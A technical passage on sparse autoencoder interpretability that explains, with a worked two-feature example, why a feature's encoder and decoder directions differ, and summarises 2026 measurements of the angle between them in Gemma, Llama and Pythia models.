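The encoder and decoder directions of a feature can differ because features overlap. Suppose activations are sums of two features with decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If we use d₁ as the first feature's encoder direction, that encoder responds with 0.6 to an activation that contains only the second feature. The encoder direction w₁ = (1, −0.75) avoids this, since w₁·d₁ = 1 and w₁·d₂ = 0. This direction is 37 degrees from d₁.

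The preferred direction of the first feature is then (0.8, −0.6), or 1.25d₁ − 0.75d₂. It contains a negative amount of the second feature, although ReLU features are never negative. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, cite Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns as their reason for using decoder directions to represent features.

An autoencoder can also handle overlap with a bias. If each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and the two never occur together, the encoder vector (2.5, 0) with a bias of −1.5 works. This vector points along d₁, and the unit gives 1 for d₁ and 0 for d₂. But when both features are present it gives 2.5 instead of 1. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) analyse these options in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. In their theory, if the encoder has to equal the decoder and can't use biases or longer vectors,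 training pushes features that occur together towards being at right angles to each other.

Measurements of the angle vary. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found typical angles of 24 to 50 degrees across more than 600 autoencoders. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report an average cosine of about 0.8, or roughly 37 degrees, for most layers of Gemma-2-9B, but only 0.55 in early layers. The cosines for Llama-3.1-8B were lower still. In *HiPACE* (2026), 50 selected features of the small model Pythia-160m had an average cosine of 0.94. These angles are large enough to matter, but the two directions are still closely related, since random directions in spaces of this size are almost at right angles.

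Zhang and Wang explain the gap differently from Costa and Tolooshams. Activations cluster around a mean direction, so an encoder vector close to that direction would switch its feature on for almost every input. Encoder directions therefore have to be nearly perpendicular to the mean. But Zhang and Wang also measured nearly the same angle between decoder directions and the mean, so this can't be the whole explanation. Overlap between features explains the gap more directly.

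They also describe two features that activate in different contexts but add similar vectors to the model's activations. One responds to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". The cosine is only 0.21 between their encoder directions but 0.74 between their decoder directions. In 18 prompts where both features were off, adding either decoder direction to the activations usually raised the score of "aim" as the next word by a similar amount.

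Liu and Deng compared encoder directions with the embedding of every token, and decoder directions with the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the tokens that best matched the encoder direction formed a coherent group for many features in early layers, but for almost none after the first third of the layers. For decoder directions, the share of features with a coherent group rose from near zero to over 50% in the last layer. In two Gemma-2 models, which use the same vectors for input tokens and next-token scores, both shares were high in the first layers, lower in the middle and higher again near the end. Scoring the vocabulary with w is therefore more informative in some models and layers than in others.

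*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that forcing the two directions to be equal removes a fault in small artificial examples, in which a feature for a general concept stays off in certain cases because a more specific feature has taken over. With equal directions, a single vector would also show both what activates a feature and what it writes. But in the two-feature example, the first feature would again respond to the second unless a bias suppressed the response.
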